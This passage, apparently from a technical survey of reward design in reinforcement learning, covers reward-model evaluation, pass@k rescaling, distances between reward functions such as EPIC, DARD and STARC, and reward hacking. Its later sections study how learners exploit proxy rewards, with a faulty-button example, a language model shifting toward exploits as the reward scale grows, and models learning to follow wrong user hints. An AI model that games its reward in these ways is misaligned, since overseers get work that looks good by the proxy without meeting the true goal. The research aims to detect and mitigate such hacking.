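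The pattern had exceptions. In some runs where one constraint was much easier than the other, the model learned to satisfy both with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward. If the model almost never satisfies both constraints at the start, the all-or-nothing reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite work in which training worked better when it started with partial credit and switched later.

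#### Harm-aware accuracy

The same analysis suggests a better test for reward models, called harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair as an error. Harm-aware accuracy does not count the pair if the worse output scores below the language model's current average reward, since training will not reinforce that output. Suppose the average is 0.5. If a reward model gives 0.2 to the better output and 0.3 to the worse one, only ordinary accuracy counts an error. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.7, both measures count an error.

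Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less true reward. Giving more weight to outputs that the language model was likely to write did not help consistently. Even the improved measure had a correlation below 0.4 with the true gain, and in some settings the correlation was negative. This may be partly because such tests use only rankings as ground truth, and rankings leave out the gaps between rewards.

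### Changing the gaps to control sharpening

Developers can also change the gaps on purpose. Reinforcement learning often makes a language model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but reduces the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. In this effect, called sharpening, training concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily. One remedy is to train for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

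Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove that with a KL penalty, this is the same as ordinary training on a rescaled reward. For right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policy for pass@k is also the optimal policy for a single attempt if the reward on each prompt is multiplied by

k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹

where p* is the success rate at that optimum. One can compute p* in advance from the starting success rate, k and β. The multiplier is small for prompts that the model solves reliably and large for hard ones. The table shows its effect on an easy and a hard prompt for k = 2 and β = 0.5.

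| Success rate at the start | Multiplier | Optimum for one attempt | Optimum for pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 98.5% | 92.4% |
| 1% | 1.60 | 6.9% | 19.9% |

Like the earlier change to scores on mathematics and poetry prompts, the multiplier preserves the ranking of outputs for each prompt but can change the ranking of policies. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the multiplier.

For graded rewards, the corresponding aim is to raise the highest reward among k attempts. The equivalent transformation also changes the gaps within a prompt, multiplying the gap between two neighbouring rewards by kFᵏ⁻¹. Here F is the probability, at the new optimum, that an output scores no higher than the lower of the two rewards. This shrinks gaps near the bottom and can widen those near the top.

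Applied to reward A with k = 16 and β = 0.5, this shrinks the gap between the worst and middle outputs from 0.99 to about 0.0005 and widens the gap between the middle and best outputs from 0.01 to about 0.13. With 16 attempts, the model is almost certain to write something better than the worst output, so only the best output can add much. The transformed reward has the shape of B, but it is small because the gap between the middle and best outputs in A is so small, and the penalised optimum gives the best output a probability of only 1.3 per cent.

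Matrenok and colleagues first replace each graded reward with a win rate, the share of the starting model's outputs that score no higher. This keeps the outputs in the same order and makes the transformation easy to compute from a fixed set of samples. The formula assumes rewards have no ties, so it is only approximate for rewards such as the share of tests a program passes.

They trained two models with 4 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on AIME 2026, a harder competition. The gains from training for a single attempt shrank as the number of attempts at test time grew. Training with k above 1 usually produced smaller gains at one attempt but larger gains at many attempts. The smaller model showed the same pattern on programming problems with graded rewards. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the rescaled reward matched an existing method for training on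 pass@k, although it needed only one new output per prompt at each step instead of k.

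## Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

Researchers often test a reward-learning method on a task whose true reward they know, then measure how close the learned reward is to it. They usually do this by training a policy on the learned reward and scoring that policy by the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can mislead, because the policy may score badly when the learned reward is right but training failed, and may score well when the learned reward is wrong. For example, if the true ranking of three places from best to worst is A, B, C and the learned ranking is A, C, B, the policy still goes to A, and the error has no effect until A becomes unavailable. Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions directly, without training a policy.

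### Why subtraction misleads

One way to measure the distance between two reward functions is to subtract one from the other for every possible step, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. This distance can be smaller for a reward with opposite preferences than for one with the same preferences. For example, suppose a learner moves between two rooms, X and Y, and can stay or cross at each step. The discount factor is 0.5, and the only reward is 8 for staying in Y. The table compares this reward with a shaped copy, which uses a potential of 0 in X and 8 in Y, and with a reversed reward, which deducts 1 for staying in Y.

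| Step | Original | Shaped copy | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X to Y | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Y to X | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Y to Y | 8 | 4 | −1 |
| Distance from the original by subtraction | 0 | 9.8 | 9 |

The shaped copy ranks all policies in the same order as the original and the reversed reward ranks them in the opposite order, yet subtraction puts the reversed reward closer to the original. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that scale causes the same problem. By subtraction, a reward is far from a large multiple of itself, while a tiny reward is close to its negative.

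A useful distance must therefore be zero between some reward functions that assign different rewards. Mathematicians call this a pseudometric. It differs from an ordinary distance only in that two distinct functions may be at distance zero. Every function is still at distance zero from itself, the distance from R₁ to R₂ still equals the distance from R₂ to R₁, and going from R₁ to R₂ through a third function is still never shorter than going directly.

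When the true reward takes a lot of resources to query, a researcher can build a stand-in once and compare learned rewards with that instead. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, then by the triangle inequality, any learned reward within 0.1 of the stand-in is within 0.15 of the true reward.

The three main distances follow the same recipe:

1. Replace each reward function with a standard version of itself, its canonical form, which is the same for all its shaped copies.
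2. Divide out the scale.
3. Measure how far apart the results are.

### EPIC

The distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed is called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γE[R(S, A, S')]

Here A is a random action, and S and S' are two states drawn independently from the same distribution. The three averages are the mean reward for leaving s', the mean reward for leaving s, and the mean reward overall.

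Shaping cancels out of this expression because the amounts it adds to the four terms sum to zero. If m is the average potential, shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first term, γ(γm − Φ(s')) to the second, −(γm − Φ(s)) to the third and −γ(γm − m) to the fourth.

When the two rooms are equally likely, the original reward averages 0 on leaving X, 4 on leaving Y and 2 overall. The shaped copy averages 2, −2 and 0.

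| Step | Canonical form of the original | Canonical form of the shaped copy |
|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 − 0 = −1 |
| X to Y | 0 + 0.5 × 4 − 0 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 4 + 0.5 × (−2) − 2 − 0 = 1 |
| Y to X | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 − 0.5 × 2 = −5 | −8 + 0.5 × 2 + 2 − 0 = −5 |
| Y to Y | 8 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 5 | 4 + 0.5 × (−2) + 2 − 0 = 5 |

EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical forms, which is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation over a chosen set of steps (the coverage distribution). Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so this calculation completes the recipe's last two steps. The two columns are identical, so ρ is 1 and the distance is 0. It would still be 0 if the shaped copy were ten times as large. For the reversed reward, ρ is −1 and the distance is 1, the maximum. Without the canonical form, the Pearson distance between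 the original and its shaped copy would be 0.51.

The seemingly simpler method of correlating the returns of whole episodes works only if all episodes start in the same state. Shaping lowers each return by the potential of the start state, so when start states vary, a large potential can raise or lower the correlation arbitrarily. In a simple task where an agent moves along a line, Gleave and colleagues found that this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC correctly gave a distance of less than 0.001.

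### DARD and realistic steps

EPIC's averages include steps from any state to any other, even impossible ones. This is a weakness when the reward is learned. For example, a household robot's reward model was not trained on steps where the robot teleports across a room, so its score for such a step is close to arbitrary, but EPIC still includes that score in its averages.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replace the random states with ones that the robot could actually reach. Their distance, DARD, uses the canonical form

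C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S'')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γE[R(S', A, S'')]

where S' is a state that could follow s, and S'' is one that could follow s'. Shaping cancels as before, and the final step again takes the Pearson distance. The price is that the user needs a model of the environment's dynamics, and the result may not hold if those dynamics change.

The last term still contains some impossible steps, because it pairs a successor of s with a successor of s'. Suppose a robot in a row of rooms can stay or move one room at a time. For a step from room 3 to room 4, S' can be room 2 and S'' room 5, so the term includes a jump of three rooms. This jump is much closer to the reward model's training data than a jump across the whole building.

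Both methods also need rewards for most of the steps that enter their averages. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that datasets rarely contain that many. On a ten-by-ten grid there are at least 10,000 combinations of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them. Their distance, SRRD, adds more averages to the canonical form so that shaping cancels more reliably when the data are sparse. In their experiments, SRRD gave smaller distances between rewards inferred from the same agent, and larger distances between those from different agents, than the earlier methods did.

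### STARC and advantages

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances. Its canonical form has to remove S'-redistribution, the shifting of reward between an action's possible next states, as well as shaping. One choice that does both is

C(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S')] − V(s)

where V is the value function of some fixed policy under R, such as a policy that acts at random, and the average is over the next states that the action can lead to. This is the action's advantage under that policy. Shaping leaves advantages unchanged, and the average removes redistribution. In the earlier parcel example, the rewards P, Q and R therefore have the same canonical form under STARC, whereas EPIC treats them as different.

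In the two rooms, a policy that stays or crosses at random has a value of 2 in X and 6 in Y under the original reward. The advantages are −1, 1, −5 and 5, the same numbers that EPIC gave. The two methods differ in most environments, but they agree here because the random policy makes both rooms equally likely next, whichever room the agent is in now.

The user then divides each canonical form by its size and measures the distance between the results. Several measures of size qualify, including the square root of the summed squares (the L2 norm), the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm), and the difference in expected return between the best and worst policies.

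In the proof of the policy-order theorem, each reward is a linear function on the region of occupancy measures, and it rises fastest in one direction. Every STARC distance equals the angle between the two rewards' directions, up to constant factors. If the angle is zero, both rewards order all occupancy measures the same way.

Skalse and colleagues say their distances take little computation, since the policy stays fixed and V can be estimated from samples. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating V in large environments means training a value network, which can take nearly as much computation as the policy training that comparing reward functions directly was meant to avoid.

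### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on the regret from optimising the wrong reward. If R₁ is the true reward, and a learner follows an optimal policy for R₂ instead of one for R₁, the expected return it loses under R₁ is at most

16K · ‖R₁‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R₁‖ is the L2 norm of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the two optimal policies. For every step that either policy might take at any time, K times the step's probability in the coverage distribution must be at least the policy's probability of taking it then. If the coverage distribution leaves out a step that an optimal policy takes, no K is large enough and the bound fails.

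The bound holds for any transition probabilities that meet this condition, but it can be very loose. Suppose K is 10, γ is 0.99, the norm is 1 and all rewards lie between −1 and 1. The bound on the loss at a distance of 0.01 is then 160. Returns in this task must lie between −100 and 100, so the loss can't exceed 200 even without the theorem. The theorem is more useful for showing that the loss shrinks to zero as the distance does.

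STARC's upper bound covers all pairs of policies, not just optimal ones. If π₂ has at least as high an expected return as π₁ under R₂, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · D

where the bracket is the range of expected returns under R₁, and U is a constant that depends on the environment and the chosen STARC distance. If U is 2 and the distance is 0.05, a change of policy that does not lower the return under R₂ can cost at most 10 per cent of R₁'s range. This suits real training better than a bound on optimal policies, because most learners stop before they reach an optimum.

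The worst-case loss also has a lower bound. For any two rewards, some pair of policies that satisfies the same condition has a loss of at least L times the range times the distance, where L is another positive constant. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards are policy-order equivalent.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that any pseudometric with both kinds of bound must agree with theirs up to constant factors, and they call this result essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards. Because of these constants, two STARC distances can still rank the same three learned rewards differently. If U is large, only a very small distance gives a useful guarantee. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions.

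#### Where EPIC and DARD fall short

EPIC has neither of these bounds. Its own upper bound measures the loss relative to the size of the reward function, which can be very large even if all policies earn nearly the same reward. Suppose two reward functions both give 1,000 for certain impossible transitions but are negatives of each other on every possible transition. If the coverage distribution includes the impossible transitions, they can dominate the correlation and make the EPIC distance almost zero, even though the two reward functions rank policies in opposite orders.

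The lower bound also fails, because two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank policies alike in every environment. The earlier pair, which swaps 1 and 0.5 between staying and moving, is an example, since no combination of shaping and scaling turns one reward into the other.

Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can give a lower bound for all environments. If the next state is random whatever the learner does, every policy earns the same reward, so the loss is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by using the transition probabilities of one particular environment. But a STARC distance of zero may not hold in a different environment, as with the two rewards that agree on a slippery floor and conflict on a dry one. An EPIC distance of zero with full coverage does hold, as long as γ stays the same. A developer who expects the deployment environment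 to differ from the simulator therefore has a reason to prefer EPIC despite its weaker bounds.

Skalse and colleagues prove that DARD has no lower bound in some environments, because impossible steps can affect the distance. Their counterexample is a ring of three states in which the compared steps include impossible ones. Wulfe and colleagues draw the compared steps from real behaviour, which would avoid that case, but the last term of their canonical form would still include the jump from room 2 to room 5. Nobody has proved that DARD has an upper bound, and Skalse and colleagues do not disprove it, so the question remains open.

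### How well the distances predict trained policies

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by regression on reward labels, from comparisons of trajectories, and with two versions of AIRL, a method that infers rewards from demonstrations. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the distance misleading. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

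The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward for three coverage distributions: steps taken by a random policy, by an expert, and by a mixture of the two. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
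| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, and it ranks all four in the same order for every coverage distribution. But four rewards in two clusters are not much evidence for finer predictions. In the maze with the moved wall, policies trained on the comparison-based reward did better than those trained on the true reward, even though the true reward is at distance zero by definition.

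The distance measured for Mirage depends heavily on the coverage distribution. With expert coverage it is almost zero, because the expert never goes near the false goal, yet policies trained on Mirage fail. The distance reveals this problem only when it is computed with the mixture.

Wulfe and colleagues ran a similar test in which an agent crosses a space full of bouncing balls. One of the reward functions they compared equals the shaped true reward on possible steps and is noise on impossible ones. The distances here use steps from a random policy, and higher returns are better.

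| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 9.61 |
| Shaped copy | 0.000 | 0.000 | 12.0 |
| Shaped copy, noise on impossible steps | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 |
| Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |

EPIC puts three of these rewards far from the true one, although policies trained on them do well. In a second task with a robot arm, it put the comparison-based reward slightly closer to the true one than the regression-based reward (0.165 against 0.182), but the policy trained on the comparison-based reward had a return of 32.8, against 82.3 for the other. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly. However, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly where neighbouring steps have almost the same reward, as with a robot that moves in tiny increments, because noise in the reward model is then larger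 than the real differences.

Skalse and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They built 223 pseudometrics from different canonical forms, normalisations and final distances, and tested them on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments, each with 32 states and four actions. For each pseudometric, they measured the correlation between the distance and the regret from following an optimal policy for the wrong reward.

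| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with L2 norms | 0.856 |
| STARC with L1 norms | 0.873 |

Eight of the ten best pseudometrics were STARC distances that use advantages. With the same normalisation and final distance, the advantage-based canonical form beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 cases. The choice of norms can matter even more than the canonical form. One unsuitable combination lowered the correlation for EPIC's form to 0.052.

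These environments were small enough for exact calculation, but in the robot-arm task Skalse and colleagues had to estimate STARC distances from samples. On this scale, 0 means equivalent and 2 means opposite. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 instead of 0 for a shaped copy, and 1.71 instead of 2 for its negative. The estimate adds up absolute differences, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling. The rewards were still in the expected order, but a sampled distance of 0.9 isn't enough on its own to tell whether two rewards are equivalent.

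### Learned rewards that fail with a new learner

In the maze experiment, the policies that AIRL trained alongside each reward did well, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards got returns of −27.3 and −30.7. A good policy at the end of reward learning is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this failure in rewards learned from comparisons. They froze each learned reward, trained a new agent on it from a random start, and scored that agent by the true reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons. Longer training raised the original agent's score but lowered the new agents' scores.

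They hypothesize that a well-trained agent mostly produces good trajectories, so the reward model is trained on few examples of bad behaviour or of the transition from bad to good, which is where a new agent has to start. With less training between rounds, the comparisons covered the whole range of performance.

A small tabular task shows another way a learned reward can fail. An agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms, so the data contain little about the outer room. A single reward network sometimes gave a very high score to a spot in the outer room, and a new agent that optimised the network went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks reduced these false high scores, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original one. The original agents behaved much the same with one network or five, so watching them would not have revealed the problem.

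The experiments used simulated labellers and simple true rewards. In the tabular task, longer training between rounds did not clearly worsen the failures. The results show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. A later study, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), repeated the check on rewards that its method had corrected with human preferences. New agents reached near-optimal performance in all three tasks, which involved traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance fell when the new agents trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair.

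These failures limit what a distance measured on existing data can establish. Skalse and colleagues point out that a test set shows only that a reward is accurate on that data, and that optimisation moves the learner away from it. A small distance computed from the original agent's steps has the same weakness as the expert coverage that missed Mirage. Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that spreads over all plausible steps, but a learned reward's scores are least reliable on the steps that its training data lacked.

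### Distance zero and the speed of learning

Even an exact distance with perfect coverage doesn't account for how a learner trains. The three changes that can alter training without changing the order of policies are shaping, scaling and redistribution. The canonical form removes shaping, normalisation removes scale, and STARC also removes redistribution. A STARC distance of zero therefore can't be used to predict which of two rewards a learner will learn from faster.

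In the bouncing-ball experiment, the true reward and its shaped copy are at distance zero, but after training their policies returned 9.61 and 12.0 on average, with standard errors of 0.41 and 0.20. The comparison-based reward, at a DARD distance of 0.110, also produced better policies than the true reward. In the robot-arm task, the true reward and its shaped copy gave 82.4 and 78.4, a difference within the noise. The goal reward and step penalty on the 60-state chain are also at distance zero, but Q-learning learned much faster with the penalty.

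Gleave and colleagues deliberately made their distance independent of the learner, because they wanted to separate errors in the reward from failures of training. Such distances are therefore suited to checking whether two rewards express the same goal, but not to choosing which one to train on. Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest using reward comparisons to find rewards that are easier to learn from than a sparse one. A distance can confirm that a candidate expresses the same preferences as the sparse reward, but showing that it is easier to learn from requires other evidence.

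Shang and colleagues make the related criticism that the distances don't account for policy gradient. Rewards A and B from the previous section, with scores of 0, 0.99 and 1 and of 0, 0.01 and 1, have a positive distance, but it leaves out what matters for speed. If the three outputs count equally, the Pearson distance between the rewards is 0.49, whichever outputs the language model is most likely to produce at the start. Yet the starting probabilities determine which reward has the higher variance.

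Measures based on trajectories have the same limit. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient as a measure, from −1 to 1, of how similarly two rewards rank a set of trajectories. A and B score a perfect 1. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses this coefficient partly because training policies would take too many resources, and says it aims for aligned rewards "rather than reward functions that can train policies".

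### Measures that include the learner

Some recent measures take the learner into account, such as the harm-aware accuracy of Shang and colleagues from the previous section. It uses the language model's current average reward as a cutoff, so the same reward model can score differently for two language models.

Another measure comes from work on designing rewards for a particular learner. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a score from how one update on a candidate reward would change a simple learner's policy. The score depends on the learner's current policy, the true reward and a target policy, but not on the details of the learning algorithm. In its simplest version, which looks one step ahead, a reward scores well if it gives higher immediate rewards to actions that are better by the target policy's standard, in the states the learner currently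 visits.

This score can differ between two rewards that are at distance zero. In the three-state corridor, the shaped copy with V* as its potential would score better than the base reward, because only the copy gives a higher immediate reward for moving on from A than for waiting there. The score would also change as the learner improves, because a reward that helps early in training may add little once the policy already takes the right actions.

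*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) requires a designed reward to be informative and to keep the intended policy optimal. The reward should also be simple enough for people to interpret. The method treats the preferences and the training signal as separate requirements, and it can revise the reward as the learner's policy changes. But it needs an expert who already knows a good policy, so it can't be used for tasks that nobody has solved.

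*RewardBench 2* (2025) reaches a similar practical conclusion for language models. A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark is a good guide to how well it will work in best-of-N sampling. For policy gradient training, high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depends on the training setup. The paper recommends using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model in one's own training setup, rather than using the finished model.

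## Whether equivalent rewards lead to different rates of reward hacking

A learner can hack a reward only if the reward used in training, the proxy, differs from the goal it stands for. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a driving task in which the proxy is the mean speed of the cars. A learner that maximises mean speed may block a highway's on-ramps so that merging cars don't slow the traffic. If the proxy is doubled or potential-based shaping is added, blocking the ramps still ranks as high as before. Equivalent proxies therefore allow the same hacks, but a learner can find those hacks sooner, or use them more often, under one proxy than under another.

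### Hackable pairs of rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a pair of rewards as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other, and unhackable otherwise.

If two rewards are policy-order equivalent, optimizing one cannot hack the other, because J₂ = c · J₁ + b with a positive c, so any change of policy that raises one return also raises the other. Weaker kinds of agreement don't rule out hacking. Rewards A (0, 1 and 3) and B (0, 2 and 3) from the first section rank single outcomes the same way, but they are a hackable pair because swapping the sure middle outcome for a fair gamble on the other two raises the return under A but lowers it under B.

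Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse. If a pair is unhackable over all policies, and neither reward gives every policy the same return, the two rewards are policy-order equivalent. The proof is simplest when a policy may toss a coin at the start of an episode and remember the result:

1. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Score every policy from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.
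2. A policy that follows the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise scores λ under both rewards.
3. Suppose some other policy scores 0.3 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second. The mixture with λ = 0.4 is better than this policy under the first reward and worse under the second, so the pair is hackable.
4. In an unhackable pair, every policy must therefore have the same score under both rewards, which means that both rank all policies alike.

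Random policies matter for this result. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is truly worth 1, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot's policy must be deterministic, the pair is unhackable. If random policies are allowed, the robot could clean only the attic half the time and nothing otherwise. This policy gets a higher proxy reward than always cleaning only the kitchen (0.5 against 0), but a lower true reward (0.5 against 1).

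The theorem still holds when the comparison is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, because it applies to any set of policies with nonzero volume. For a finite set, however, there are always unhackable pairs that are neither equivalent nor trivial.

By this standard almost every imperfect proxy is hackable, but training on one will not necessarily lead to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work should weight each misranked pair of policies by how likely it is to come up in training.

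Two proxies that rank all policies alike have the same exploits, because any change of policy that raises one proxy and lowers the true reward also raises the other. They can still differ on a measure that weights each exploit by the chance of reaching it, because that chance depends on the learner.

### The same exploit, sooner or later

Suppose a learner can go right to the intended goal, which earns 1 under both the proxy and the true reward, or left into a side room. In the room, it can press a faulty button, which earns 2 under the proxy and 0 under the true reward, or leave, which earns 0 under both. All three outcomes end the episode. With γ at 0.9, the button is worth 1.8 from the start under the proxy, compared with 1 for the goal.

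A Q-learner has already found the goal, and its other Q-values are still zero. It takes the lower-rated action 5 per cent of the time, breaks ties at random and uses a learning rate of 1. The table shows the effect of adding shaping with different potentials for the side room and a potential of 0 everywhere else.

| Potential of the side room | Average number of episodes before the learner prefers going left | Runs in which it does so within 100 episodes |
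|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 99% |
| 0 (no shaping) | 60 | 85% |
| −2 | 240 | 55% |

With a potential of 2, entering the room earns 1.8, so one accidental visit is enough for the learner to value left above right. Without shaping, the learner has to press the button by chance and then enter the room again before its estimate for going left at the start reflects the button's reward. With a potential of −2, leaving the room earns 2. A learner that tries leaving before it tries the button keeps leaving, and presses the button only by accident.

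All three versions rank policies the same way, and given enough episodes the learner adopts the exploit under each. But a developer who stopped after 100 episodes would see very different rates of hacking across the three. The learner finds the exploit fastest when the potential is the proxy's optimal value function, which is otherwise the ideal choice for fast learning. A potential based on progress towards the intended goal would tend to delay the exploit.

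When policy gradient uses exact gradients, shaping doesn't change its updates and so doesn't change reward hacking. Multiplying the proxy reward by ten speeds up all learning tenfold, including learning the exploit.

With a KL penalty, the scale of the proxy changes how much the policy hacks even in the limit. Suppose a language model starts with a 60 per cent chance of a poor answer, 39 per cent for a good one and 1 per cent for an exploit. The proxy scores them 0, 1 and 2, but the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the formula for the best policy under the penalty gives these results:

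| Proxy multiplied by | Good answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39% | 1% |
| 1 | 61% | 4% |
| 2 | 72% | 14% |
| 5 | 21% | 79% |

The expected true reward equals the share of good answers, so it rises with the scale at first and then falls below its starting value.

Scaling down a reward or changing its shaping potential can delay or limit hacking, but the exploit still ranks highest. *Repairing Reward Functions* therefore changes the ranking by adding a correction to the proxy reward. The correction is learned by comparing trajectories of the policy trained on the proxy with those of a safe reference policy. The training loss keeps the correction near zero for pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one.

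### How reward sizes affect the spread of a behaviour

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology to relate reward values to the spread of a trait, meaning any measurable property of an output. Let s be an output's score for the trait, such as 1 if it contains an exploit and 0 if not. Let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before the update.

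1. The average trait score after the update is the old policy's average of ω · s.
2. The old policy's average of ω is 1, because the new probabilities add up to 1.
3. The change in the average trait score is therefore the average of ω · s minus the average of ω times the average of s. This is the covariance of ω and s.

A trait thus spreads if training makes outputs with that trait more likely, whether or not the reward refers to it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The covariance, estimated at each update, closely tracked this change.

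The equation also gives a prediction about reward sizes. Suppose an update multiplies each output's probability by about 1 + η · (reward − average reward), as a small step of natural policy gradient does when each output has its own logit. If a share p of outputs has the trait, one update changes that share by about

η · p(1 − p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt does not affect how the trait spreads. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number changes the speed at which it spreads, but not the direction. A transformation that preserves only the ranking of outputs can also reverse the direction.

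For example, suppose a language model sometimes fills its answers with impressive technical terms. The reward model gives four in five of these answers −1 but mistakenly gives the rest 8. Plain answers always score 0.5. The second row of the table shows the averages after each score has passed through the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that maps every number to a value between 0 and 1.

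| | Average with technical filler | Average for plain answers | Filler at the first update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.80 | 0.50 | spreads |
| After the sigmoid | 0.42 | 0.62 | declines |

Both versions rank the outputs in the same order, with the answers that fool the reward model first. Without a penalty, long training would therefore favour those answers under either version. But their probability relative to plain answers grows much more slowly with the sigmoid, which reduces their reward lead from 7.5 to 0.38.

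Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can act on the causes of misaligned behaviour.

### Bounded rewards for language models

A sigmoid is also the basis of the method that Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend. They use "shaping" for any transformation of the reward, not just the potential-based kind. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces a reward model's score r for an output with

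σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of an output that the starting model wrote for the same prompt. By default PAR averages this over ten such reference outputs, though one worked about as well.

PAR's reward rises with r, so it preserves the ranking of outputs for each prompt. It compresses large scores much more than small ones. Raising r − r_ref from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. PAR's reward and the original are therefore trajectory-order equivalent but generally not policy-order equivalent.

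Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model ranked about 70 per cent of test pairs correctly. After one epoch, they compared the trained models with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, so a score of 50 means no improvement. They used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and adjusted the scores for answer length. The table also gives scores out of ten on MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions.

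| Reward used in training | Relation to the original reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training with PPO | – | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Original reward | – | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | same policy order at any one time | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | same policy order at any one time | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | creates ties between outputs | 0% | 1.26 |
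| Log-sigmoid | same order of outputs | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | same order of outputs | 70.8% | 5.06 |

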